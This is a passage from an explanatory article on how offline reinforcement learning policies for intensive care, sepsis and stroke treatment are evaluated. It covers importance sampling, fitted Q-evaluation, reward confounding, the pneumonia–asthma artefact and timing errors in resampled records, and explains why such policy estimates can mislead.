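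*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares importance sampling to selecting the recorded treatment courses that match the policy. When a policy always recommends a single action, a patient whose recorded treatment differs from it at any step gets a weight of zero.

### How quickly the matching patients run out

A 72-hour stay in four-hour steps has 18 decisions. If clinicians agree with a fixed policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, then $0.7^{18}$, or 0.16%, of stays match the policy throughout. That is about 16 patients out of 10,000. A subgroup that makes up 5% of the records would contribute fewer than one of these patients on average, with a 44% chance of contributing none.

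| Agreement at each step | Stays that match at all 18 steps | Patients out of 10,000 | Patients from a 5% subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16% | 16 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 180 | 9 |
| 90% | 15% | 1,501 | 75 |
| 95% | 40% | 3,972 | 199 |

In practice, agreement is not independent. It is probably high throughout for stable patients who need little treatment and low for patients with complicated conditions. More patients may therefore match than the table suggests, but they may be less like the patients for whom a doctor would want advice.

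Even among the matching patients, a few may dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures this:

$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it is about 4.

The effective sample size can be very small even in a large database. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For one policy, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was almost $10^{15}$. The study cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate.

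A large effective sample size does not prove that an evaluation is good. Pei and colleagues note that if the new policy is identical to the estimated behaviour policy, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of patients, even if the behaviour policy was estimated badly.

The effective sample size also describes the whole cohort, so it can be large even when no patients of a rare kind contribute to the estimate. Suppose a policy raises survival from 80% to 83% for 95% of patients and lowers it to 50% for the other 5%. Average survival rises to 81.4%, so even a perfectly accurate evaluation of average survival would favour the policy. A doctor treating someone in the smaller group would need a separate estimate for that group, with its own effective sample size.

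### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matches. It trains a model $\hat Q$ to predict the return if a patient receives action $a$ now and the new policy decides everything afterwards. The training repeats one update over all recorded steps:

$$\hat Q_{k+1}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, \hat Q_k(s_{t+1},a')$$

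This resembles the earlier equation for the best policy, but it averages over the actions the new policy would take instead of choosing the action with the highest value. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction across patients' first recorded states.

The method can combine one patient's first day with another patient's second day, and so use far more of the data, provided the recorded state contains everything from the first day that still matters. According to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026), the method has become popular in AI research because large simulation studies found that it predicted performance with less error than other methods.

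Its weakness is that $\hat Q$ produces a number for every combination of state and action, including those that never occur in the records. For an unusual patient, that number may be entirely extrapolated. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared estimators on a simulated sepsis problem built from MIMIC-III, where researchers can calculate a policy's true value. The error of ordinary importance sampling was mostly variance, so its estimates varied widely between repetitions. The error of fitted Q-evaluation was mostly bias, so its estimates were consistently wrong in the same direction.

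A biased estimate can have a narrow confidence interval, which makes the bias harder to notice. Pei and colleagues, for example, calculated their intervals by resampling patients while keeping the fitted models fixed. These intervals measure how much the result depends on which patients were in the test data, but not how wrong the models might be.

A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct them. For a single decision, it is

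$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\bigl(G_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\hat V(s_i)$ is the predicted return under the new policy. In the shock example, suppose the model predicts that 90% of mild patients and 70% of severe patients survive with a vasopressor, so its average is 80%. Among the treated mild patients, 19 survived and the model expected 18. Among the treated severe patients, 48 survived and the model expected 56. The weighted correction is (5 × 1 − 1.25 × 8)/200, or −2.5 percentage points, which gives the correct 77.5%.

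The estimate would also be correct if the weights were wrong but the predictions were right, because the predictions would need no correction. If both are wrong, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be correct. For example, a weight of 2 for everyone and the same faulty predictions give an estimate of 73%. In longer courses of treatment, the correction includes products of weights, so it can become as erratic as importance sampling. Pei and colleagues point out that their doubly robust estimates can fall outside the range of possible returns.

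### What the estimates assume

All these methods need support, meaning records of similar patients who received the treatment the policy recommends. Without such records, importance sampling has no patients to reweight, and fitted Q-evaluation has to extrapolate from other patients or treatments.

They also assume no unmeasured confounding. If the records in the shock example omitted severity, the analyst would see that clinicians treated half of the patients, give each treated patient a weight of 2, and estimate survival at 67% instead of 77.5%. Data from more patients would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes the assumption as likely to be false for sepsis in MIMIC-III, because clinicians probably used information that the database lacks.

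Importance sampling also requires a correct behaviour policy, and fitted Q-evaluation requires correct predictions, while a doubly robust estimate requires at least one of the two. Each recorded action must also represent the same treatment that the policy would give. An estimate for one of the AI Clinician's dose levels describes the mixture of doses that clinicians gave within that level, which may differ from the dose a new patient receives.

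An estimator's assumptions can determine whether one policy looks better than another. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) evaluated simple fluid policies on sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using a measure based on organ-failure scores, where lower values are better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always giving intravenous fluid and 67.2 for never giving it, with overlapping confidence intervals, so there was no clear difference between the policies. Another estimator, which allows for actions hidden from the records, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap, which suggests that fluid helps.

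Researchers can require two estimators to agree before they trust either. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* required fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimate to differ by no more than 0.02. They differed by 0.055 with the original reward and by 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right. The researchers capped the weights in the doubly robust estimate at 10, which shrinks its correction and pulls it towards the model's own predictions. Both estimators also use the same records, so an unrecorded confounder can bias both.

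### When random doses score higher than doctors

A simple way to test an evaluation method is to give it policies that nobody would want to follow. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this with sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and the usual 25 dose combinations. It compared ten policies: four from offline reinforcement learning, one that imitated clinicians and five crude ones that ignored the patient's condition. The crude policies included almost never giving either drug, almost always giving the maximum of both, and choosing doses at random. With nine performance measures, three rewards, 13 patient groups and five repetitions, there were 17,550 evaluations.

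The table gives some of the results for all test patients. The survival reward is +100 or −100 at the end of the stay, and the other reward is based on organ-failure scores with a smaller bonus for survival. Conservative Q-learning is an offline method that lowers the estimated value of rare actions.

| Policy | Survival reward, weighted importance sampling | Survival reward, doubly robust | Organ-failure reward, weighted importance sampling |
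|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual return | 61.5 | – | 9.5 |
| Neither drug | 84.3 | −0.95 | 13.3 |
| Maximum of both drugs | −89.1 | −0.38 | −12.3 |
| Random doses | 86.8 | −0.58 | 16.3 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 86.7 | −0.54 | 15.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.4 | −0.51 | 13.8 |

Weighted importance sampling rates withholding both drugs from patients with sepsis much higher than their doctors' actual treatment. With the organ-failure reward, random doses also outscored all four learned policies. The two estimators also give conflicting rankings. Giving everyone the maximum doses scores by far the worst in the first column, but in the second it ranks above random doses, imitation and conservative Q-learning.

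Two of the learned policies and two crude ones, including withholding both drugs, all scored exactly 84.29 with the survival reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is the return of a patient who survives an 18-step stay, since $100 \times 0.99^{17} = 84.29$. The estimates probably went wrong because almost all the weight fell on one or a few such survivors.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour model, which tends to make its largest errors on actions to which it assigns a small probability. Those actions also produce the largest weights. The researchers tried to correct the probabilities by calibration, a standard adjustment that brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but this moved more probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger. With the survival reward, random doses still outscored the clinicians. The value model used for the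 doubly robust estimates often failed to predict whether a patient would survive.

The subgroup results are the most troubling for anyone treating an unusual patient. Luo and colleagues divided the patients into 12 groups by how quickly and how steadily an early-warning score based on vital signs changed during their stay. In two neighbouring groups of moderately improving patients, the clinicians' average returns were almost the same, at 67.5 and 68.7, but random doses scored −94.1 in the first group and 88.6 in the second.

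In some patient groups, a learned policy did better than imitation in both estimated value and agreement with clinicians. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular kinds of patient. That is possible, but the estimates vary by more than 180 points, so they are a poor basis for choosing those patients. The groups also depend on how the score changed over the stay, which a doctor cannot know when treatment begins.

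The study used one dataset and simple linear models, so more flexible methods might have learned better policies. But the choice of model would not explain the high scores for giving random doses or no drugs, since neither policy is learned. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that every evaluation include crude policies and a policy that imitates clinicians. If a policy that ignores the patient scores higher than the doctors, readers have reason to doubt the other scores too.

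### Checking whether the weights make patients comparable

A covariate balance check tests the weights without using outcomes. In the shock example, 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated. With the correct weights, severely ill patients make up half of each group, as they do in the whole cohort. If the behaviour model had wrongly given everyone a 50% chance of treatment, the weighted groups would still differ, and the analyst would know the weights were wrong.

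Spear and colleagues applied this check to the sepsis problem, using the AI Clinician's time steps and actions. They trained their own behaviour models because earlier studies of this problem with continuous patient states had not used any. At each step, they compared groups of patients who had received different sequences of treatment and measured whether weighting made the groups more alike.

On test data, weighting improved the balance for only the first two steps, or eight hours of treatment. When the researchers considered fluids alone, which reduced the number of actions from 25 to five, the improvement lasted four steps. Later in the stay, weighting made the groups less alike than they were without it. Some of the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

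Analysts usually control such weights by capping them or by dividing them by their total, as weighted importance sampling does. Spear and colleagues show that both techniques made the balance falsely appear to improve throughout the stay, so it looked best when the data contained the least information. Late in a stay, nearly every weight reaches the cap, so almost all patients have the same weight and the comparison is essentially unweighted again. Dividing by the total has a similar effect once very few patients share a treatment sequence.

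Poor balance doesn't prove that the published sepsis policies are harmful or even that their estimates are biased. Spear and colleagues offer two explanations: the behaviour models or recorded variables may be inadequate, or the check may be too erratic over so many steps. Sample size also matters, since the training data gave equally poor results when cut to the size of the test data. Either way, they conclude that these studies can't be considered statistically robust.

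Good balance would not rule out hidden confounding either, though Spear and colleagues describe the check as a test for it. An analyst can compare only what the records contain, so weights that balance blood pressure and lactate perfectly may still leave one group much frailer than the other if frailty was not recorded.

### Changing the reward and restricting the policy

A Dutch team has proposed ways to make evaluation more informative, using ventilator settings for COVID-19 patients as an example. The policies chose the concentration of oxygen and the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. The team trained 69,120 models on data from 70% of 1,118 intensive care admissions and derived two policies from each model. One always chose the setting with the highest estimated value, and the other could move only one level up or down from the current setting. This restriction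 prevents abrupt changes but also rules out a large change when a patient needs one.

The reward combined short-term measures, such as blood oxygen, with long-term outcomes, such as survival. Since nobody knows the right balance between them, the team trained policies under six different weightings, then evaluated each policy under the five it had not been trained on. Of 17,182 policies that did well in the first evaluation, 44% failed this one. Many rewards fit the same records, so this test helps by removing policies that look good only under one choice of reward. However, all the evaluations used the same Dutch data, so the surviving policies may still fail at a hospital with different patients.

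Choosing the policy with the highest estimate from so many also tends to exaggerate how good it is. Suppose 500 policies are equally good, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest estimate will typically be about 15 points too high. The Dutch team compared far more than 500 policies on about 335 test admissions. Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh data can correct this exaggeration, but not confounding that affects both datasets.

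The team also introduced delta-Q, the difference between the estimated value of the policy's action and that of the doctor's:

$$\Delta Q(s) = \hat Q(s, a_{policy}) - \hat Q(s, a_{doctor})$$

A map of delta-Q shows where the model predicts the greatest benefit from changing treatment. In this study, delta-Q was largest at low pressures and low oxygen concentrations. The team suggests that a sudden change in delta-Q could also alert a doctor to reassess a patient.

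Delta-Q is easy to read, but it comes from the same model that produced the recommendation. If the policy always picks the action with the highest $\hat Q$, the doctor's choice can never score higher, so delta-Q is never negative. A large value may mean that the doctor missed something, or that the model overestimated the value of a treatment that such patients rarely received. For an unusual patient, the second explanation is often more likely, but delta-Q alone doesn't show which is correct.

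### What a readable policy adds

Inspecting a policy can reveal problems that its score doesn't show. One of the Dutch policies that had good results under every weighting was based on a model that assigned unusually low values to a particular combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure. The policy's recommendations looked reasonable, but the team thought this bias could rule it out for clinical use. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) likewise describes a harmful pattern that standard evaluation missed.

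With a readable policy, researchers can also report the evidence for each recommendation separately. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree contains 400 patients, of whom 12 received the recommended dose and nine of those survived. The survival rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 91%. A doctor who sees these numbers beside the recommendation can tell how little evidence supports it, which a single score for the whole tree would hide. Each leaf's numbers describe only one decision, though, so a doctor can't add them up to find the effect of following the tree for three days.

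If the behaviour policy is also a tree, as in the method of Matsson and colleagues, doctors can examine the treatment probabilities used to compute the weights. They might notice that a leaf combines patients in shock with patients recovering from surgery, and that a treatment that looks rare there is routine for one of these groups. Correcting the tree would then correct some of the largest weights.

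Making a policy readable does not reveal the outcomes of treatments that nobody gave or the reasons for treatment that nobody recorded. A high score would not show whether extra fluid is safe for the man with pneumonia and unrecorded heart failure, and neither would a leaf of the decision tree full of patients who did well with more fluid. Measuring what extra fluid does to patients like him would take a trial.

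## When the learned structure reflects artefacts of the records

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made them appear low-risk.

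The rule reflected how hospitals treated asthma patients, not what asthma does to someone with pneumonia, even though it drove the predictions and the data supported it. Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, while asthma patients die 20% of the time with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care. If hospitals send 90% of asthma patients to intensive care, 6.5% of them die, and asthma looks protective. At a hospital that sends only 20%, 17% would die, but the rule would still classify them as low-risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* states that asthma patients have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

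The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, they ranked patients correctly 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to correct a neural network for asthma, but not what else it might have learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

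Caruana and colleagues later applied a more accurate readable model to the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model gives each feature, such as age or temperature, its own graph of risk scores, then adds up these scores and those for ten pairs of features. It ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, slightly better than logistic regression (84.3%) and an unreadable random forest (84.6%). It again made the dangerous error of rating asthma as protective, but a doctor could see this in the asthma graph and delete or redraw it.

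Deleting the asthma graph gives asthma patients the same risk as similar patients without asthma, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients' risk is much higher if they stay out of hospital. The records don't show how much higher, so a doctor would have to estimate it to correct the model. Removing asthma from the data and retraining might not help either, because the model could learn the same pattern from a related feature such as wheezing.

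Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but other graphs were harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma but wanted to investigate before changing anything. Predicted risk jumped at around age 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently, or perhaps by chance. Answering these questions would take evidence from outside the model.

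Whether such a pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer needs to predict who will die under the usual care. A treatment policy changes that care, so it can't rely on patterns that the usual care produced.

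### Treatment withdrawn for reasons that nobody recorded

Doctors may reduce a vasopressor because a patient is recovering, or because the patient is dying and has moved to comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. The doses can look the same in the records, but dying patients often have high lactate. A model trained on both groups may learn to reduce treatment when lactate is high, although sepsis guidelines recommend the opposite.

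*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* calls this failure toxic mimicry. It cites a review in which the share of dying intensive care patients whose doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A rule learned from withdrawals at one hospital could therefore describe care at another poorly, and using it to guide treatment could be dangerous.

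Two neural networks, trained on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, recommend continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor based on up to 24 hours of measurements in four-hour steps. The imitation model predicts the doses clinicians gave, and it also takes the patient's previous doses as input. The shielded model doesn't use previous doses. It also learns from outcomes, with a penalty on the estimated value of treatments absent from the records.

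The imitation model scored better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the shielded model. This is a weak test of medical judgement, because doses often stay the same from one step to the next and a model can do well by repeating the last one. The imitation model also had a higher estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation (65.29 compared with 63.43), but the difference is small, since the estimates varied by about one point between training runs.

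The researchers then ran three counterfactual clinical audits, in which they changed some of a patient's recorded measurements and checked whether the recommended doses changed as medical knowledge suggests they should.

One audit adds random noise to creatinine, leaves the other measurements alone and calculates how far the recommended doses move on average:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2\right]$$

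Here $\pi(s)$ contains the doses recommended for the original measurements and $\pi(\tilde{s})$ those for the altered ones. The researchers chose creatinine because they considered it irrelevant to blood pressure treatment, so a low score is better. That choice is debatable because creatinine reflects kidney function, which doctors may consider when giving fluid.

The audit for toxic mimicry holds lactate constant throughout the 24 hours and calculates the average intensity of treatment. It does this at 15 lactate levels, from two standard deviations below the average to five above it. A rank correlation then measures how consistently treatment rises with lactate, from −1 if treatment falls with every increase to +1 if it rises with every increase.

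The remaining audit lowers blood pressure in ten steps, first on its own and then with heart rate and lactate rising at the same time. The vasopressor dose should increase faster in the second case, because the patient is in more danger. The score compares the slopes of the two responses:

$$\Delta = |\beta_{\text{all signs}}| - |\beta_{\text{pressure only}}|$$

The table shows the results, with the creatinine scores averaged over five training runs.

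| Measure | Imitation model | Shielded model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting clinicians' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Sensitivity to creatinine, MIMIC-III | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Correlation of treatment with lactate, MIMIC-III | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Extra response when all signs worsen, MIMIC-III | about 0 | positive |
| Sensitivity to creatinine, MIMIC-IV | 0.062 | 0.003 |
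| Extra response when all signs worsen, MIMIC-IV | negative | positive |

As lactate rose, the imitation model's treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level, then partly recovered at extreme lactate values. The shielded model's treatment rose steadily, but only by about 10% over the whole range. Its correlation of +1.00 shows that the direction was always right, but doesn't measure whether the increase was large enough. The intensity score combines fluid and vasopressor, so it doesn't show which of them the imitation model reduced.

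The researchers tested both models on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. In this test, the imitation model recommended less vasopressor when all signs worsened than when only blood pressure fell. MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, so the test, which the researchers describe as external validation, shows little about hospitals with different habits. They report no lactate audit for MIMIC-IV.

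Withdrawal of care is a plausible explanation for the lactate result, but the study didn't test it. The data had no label for comfort care, so the researchers inferred the cause from the pattern. They could retrain the imitation model without the patients whose notes mention comfort care and check whether the pattern disappears. The two models also differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which feature of the shielded model helped. One of those features is a weighting scheme meant to reduce the influence of withdrawals, which gives less weight to common actions and more to rare ones. If withdrawal was rare among patients in a particular condition, the scheme would have increased its influence.

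#### Judging a policy by guidelines

The lactate audit is based on the assumption that higher lactate should always lead to more treatment. This is reasonable on average across many patients with septic shock, but it can be wrong for an individual. Extra fluid might harm the man with pneumonia and unrecorded heart failure, however high his lactate is. For a patient who has chosen comfort care, reducing the vasopressor is the right decision. A policy that treated such patients correctly could score worse on the audit than one that gave every patient more treatment as lactate rose.

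The altered patients may also be unrealistic. A patient's lactate would rarely reach five standard deviations above average without other measurements changing too. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats measurements as if they could vary independently.

They also stress that passing the audits doesn't prove that a policy helps patients. In a septic shock trial they cite, all patients received vasopressors to reach the recommended blood pressure, but outcomes still differed by drug. An audit based on guidelines can detect when a policy contradicts established knowledge, but it can't confirm that a policy improves on that knowledge, which is the purpose of offline reinforcement learning.

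#### Could a doctor have read the error?

The imitation model is a neural network, so nobody could have found the error by reading it. In a decision tree, the same error might appear as a branch that recommends less vasopressor when lactate is above 6 mmol/L. A doctor would probably object to that branch as quickly as to the asthma rule.

The error could also be harder to notice. In the arthritis trees described earlier, the previous treatment dominated the predictions. A sepsis tree that splits first on the previous dose might similarly contain a branch that keeps lowering a vasopressor once the dose has started to fall. That looks like ordinary weaning of a recovering patient, and the branch would not show that many of the patients in it were dying. To find out, a doctor would have to check how many of them died, and perhaps read some of their notes.

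### Rewards that encode how ill the patient already was

A reward can mislead even if researchers wrote it themselves and everyone can read it. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study mentioned earlier, shows how this can happen with an ordinary clinical outcome. It covers 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals after guidelines changed in 2018. In the acute phase and again at discharge, the policy chose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and cholesterol-lowering statins.

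The final reward used the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke:

$$r = -\frac{\text{mRS}}{6} - 0.3 \times [\text{death}] + 0.1 \times [\text{mRS} \le 1]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0.1 for a patient without symptoms, −0.5 for one with a score of 3, and −1.3 for one who dies. Few doctors would object to these preferences, but disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. In this study, a model given no information about treatment explained 70% of the variation in disability scores, and treatment can account for only part of the rest.

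To separate treatment from severity, the study subtracted each patient's predicted disability from the actual score. The adjusted reward is

$$r_{\text{adj}} = -\frac{\text{mRS} - \hat f(x)}{6}$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction. Suppose one patient had a predicted score of 4 and ended with 3, while another had a predicted score of 1 and ended with 2. The original reward is higher for the second patient, at −0.33 compared with −0.5. The adjusted reward is higher for the first, at +0.17 compared with −0.17, because that patient did better than expected.

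The study also tried a penalty for early deterioration, defined as a marked worsening of stroke symptoms within 72 hours. Severity affects this penalty too, so another version subtracted the predicted risk of deterioration. The table shows the policy's estimated advantage over the doctors under each reward.

| Reward | Estimated advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
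| With penalty for deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Adjusted disability | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Adjusted disability, unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted disability, adjusted penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| Adjusted disability at one year | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The policy seemed to outperform the doctors with unadjusted rewards, but it had no clear advantage after full adjustment. The one-year results from 35,744 patients followed the same pattern. The three-month advantage of 0.0101 corresponds to about 0.06 points on the disability scale, far below the study's one-point threshold for a difference that matters to patients.

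The E-value, a common check for confounding, would not have detected the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the advantage of 0.0101, the E-value was 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding, though the study had to use a non-standard conversion to calculate it. But the E-value concerns unrecorded factors, and stroke severity was recorded and had entered the evaluation through the reward.

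A prediction based only on a patient's condition before treatment is the same whichever policy the patient follows, so subtracting it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, like the shaping terms that depend only on a patient's first state. If the evaluation had fully accounted for severity, a policy's advantage would not have changed. The fall in the estimates therefore suggests that the evaluation had attributed differences in prognosis to the policy. However, the study trained a new policy for each reward, so some of the change may come from differences between the policies.

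Subtracting the prediction may also have removed some real benefit. The study estimates that this loss was at most 27% of any treatment effect. But its list of variables implies that the prediction model's inputs included patients' disability at discharge, which treatment in the acute phase could already have affected. Subtracting the prediction would then hide any benefit that had appeared by discharge. The study's simulation of the loss added an artificial benefit only to the three-month score, so it would not have detected this problem.

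A separate analysis in the study also points to little or no advantage. It looked directly at further ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery) and found no significant reduction with any of the treatments compared. It didn't use the disability prediction, so it doesn't share that weakness.

The study's summary lists five families of algorithm and 14 reward designs, but the study didn't test every combination. It first compared the five families using a single reward on an earlier selection of patients, and found no evidence that any outperformed doctors. It then compared the adjusted and unadjusted rewards using only conservative Q-learning. Other algorithms might be more or less prone to the same false improvement.

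Reading the reward could have exposed part of the problem. A stroke specialist might object that anti-clotting drugs mainly prevent another stroke, while disability at three months mostly reflects the first one. The study includes this criticism of its own reward. But the formula doesn't show how much of the score is due to stroke severity, or how an evaluation will handle severity. Learning this required comparing adjusted and unadjusted rewards.

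The error could also have misled other hospitals. With the unadjusted reward, hospitals whose doctors disagreed most with the policy seemed likely to benefit most from it, with a correlation of −0.495 between agreement and estimated benefit. After full adjustment, the correlation was −0.026. A hospital relying on the first figure might have changed its prescribing for no benefit. The study also left out about 4,900 patients with no recorded three-month outcome. Their average stroke severity was 6.8 on a standard scale, compared with 4.0 for the patients it included, so its results are least informative about severe strokes.

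### The order of events within a time step

Most policies for intensive care divide time into equal steps, but doctors may act within minutes when a patient deteriorates and then change nothing for hours. Summarising each step in a single row of data can hide what the doctor knew when choosing a treatment.

Suppose the blood pressure of the man with pneumonia averages 72 mmHg between 4:00 and 8:00. It then falls to 58, and his doctors start noradrenaline at 9:30. The readings at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 are 58, 60, 74 and 76, so the average for the second four-hour step is 67. If researchers pair the measurements and treatment from that step, the doctors appear to have started the drug at a pressure of 67. The average includes two readings that the drug had already raised, so the state contains part of the treatment's effect.

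*Off by a Beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) is about this kind of misalignment. The usual correction, used in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, is to pair each treatment with the measurements from the step before it, so that the treatment can't have affected the measurements used to explain it.

But the correction can create another error when a patient deteriorates and is treated within the same step. In the example, the corrected data pair the noradrenaline with the earlier average of 72 and treat 67 as the result. The drug now appears to have lowered the man's blood pressure, although the pressure rose from 60 to 76 after he received it. Both the policy and the dynamics learned from such data would be wrong, and a reward inferred with those dynamics might be wrong too.

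Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied MIMIC-IV patients receiving insulin infusions and identified glucose measurements that were followed by a change in the insulin rate. When both events fell within the same interval, resampling reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of cases. Reversals were common even with one-hour intervals and became more common with longer ones. Averaging also hid dangerous glucose levels. For example, readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L average 6, which is normal, although 3 is dangerously low.

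They then tested the consequences in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program acted as the clinician and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals. The researchers trained policies by behaviour cloning and two offline reinforcement learning methods, applying each method to the resulting records and to versions resampled at 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour intervals.

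Policies trained on the original records by offline reinforcement learning clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. All the policies trained on records resampled into four-hour steps did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation on the resampled records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for policies trained on two-hour or four-hour steps, but in the simulator these policies did no better than the clinician, and some did worse. The evaluation data contained the same false sequences of events as the training data, so policies that learned those sequences received high estimates.

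The policies trained on 10-minute steps used records that kept events in the right order, and the estimates of their value were fairly accurate. But the training assumed that insulin could be adjusted every 10 minutes, and most of these policies did no better than the clinician. A high dose chosen because it could soon be reduced can do harm if nobody returns for two hours. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using methods that account for the interval between decisions.

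These effects may differ in size for sepsis. Frost and colleagues chose the intervals between decisions at random, while doctors check more often on patients they are worried about. The virtual patients also had fewer measurements than real ones, so resampling may have removed a larger share of the useful information. Still, Frost and colleagues found that 43 of 50 published studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare had used resampled data, and 45 had evaluated their policies only on old records, so this kind of error could have gone unnoticed in most of them.

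#### Shorter steps for sepsis

The AI Clinician's four-hour steps became the standard for sepsis research. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared them with steps of one, two and eight hours, using 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. It adjusted the fluid levels to the step length, so that the second-highest level was always 250 to 500 mL per hour. It also translated each policy's doses into the other step lengths to test all the policies on the same data.

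On test data with one-hour steps, policies trained with one-hour and two-hour steps had estimated values of 95.8 and 96.3, on a scale where 100 means every patient survives. The eight-hour policy scored 93.3 and the clinicians 94.1. On test data with four-hour steps, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. The researchers favoured one-hour or two-hour steps based on these results, which came from the more stable of two training methods. But most of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The policies also recommended very different doses from those clinicians gave, which the researchers say may limit the policies' clinical usefulness.

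Policies with shorter steps are harder to evaluate because each patient's record then contains more decisions on which the policy and the clinicians can disagree. For candidate policies, the effective sample size reached more than 350 patients with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Step length is therefore a compromise between preserving the order of events and having enough matching patients.

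The comparison also can't show how much harm resampling does, because all of its test data were resampled. The insulin study found that harm only by running the policies in a simulator that kept the original timing. To compare all four step lengths, the sepsis study also had to exclude stays shorter than eight hours. It therefore omits patients who died or recovered very quickly, and the timing of treatment may have mattered most for some of them.

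#### What a reader can and cannot see

A doctor could notice a timing error if it reversed a familiar rule, for example by making a tree raise insulin when glucose was low. But a policy that starts noradrenaline at 67 mmHg instead of 60 just looks cautious, and a reader might well find a reason for it, as the intensivist did for the unexpectedly low threshold in the hypotension table.

The printed tree doesn't show whether 67 was the last reading before treatment or an average that includes readings taken afterwards. A doctor would need the original recorded times to find out. A readable policy makes that check manageable, because the doctor can look up 20 patients from the doubtful branch and see what their blood pressure was just before they started the drug.

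## How patients can differ from the cohort, and what happened when models were moved

Artefacts of timing and treatment can mislead doctors even at the hospital that supplied the records. At another hospital, the patients, staff and computer systems also differ from those the model learned from. The errors that result depend on the kind of difference.

### Six kinds of difference

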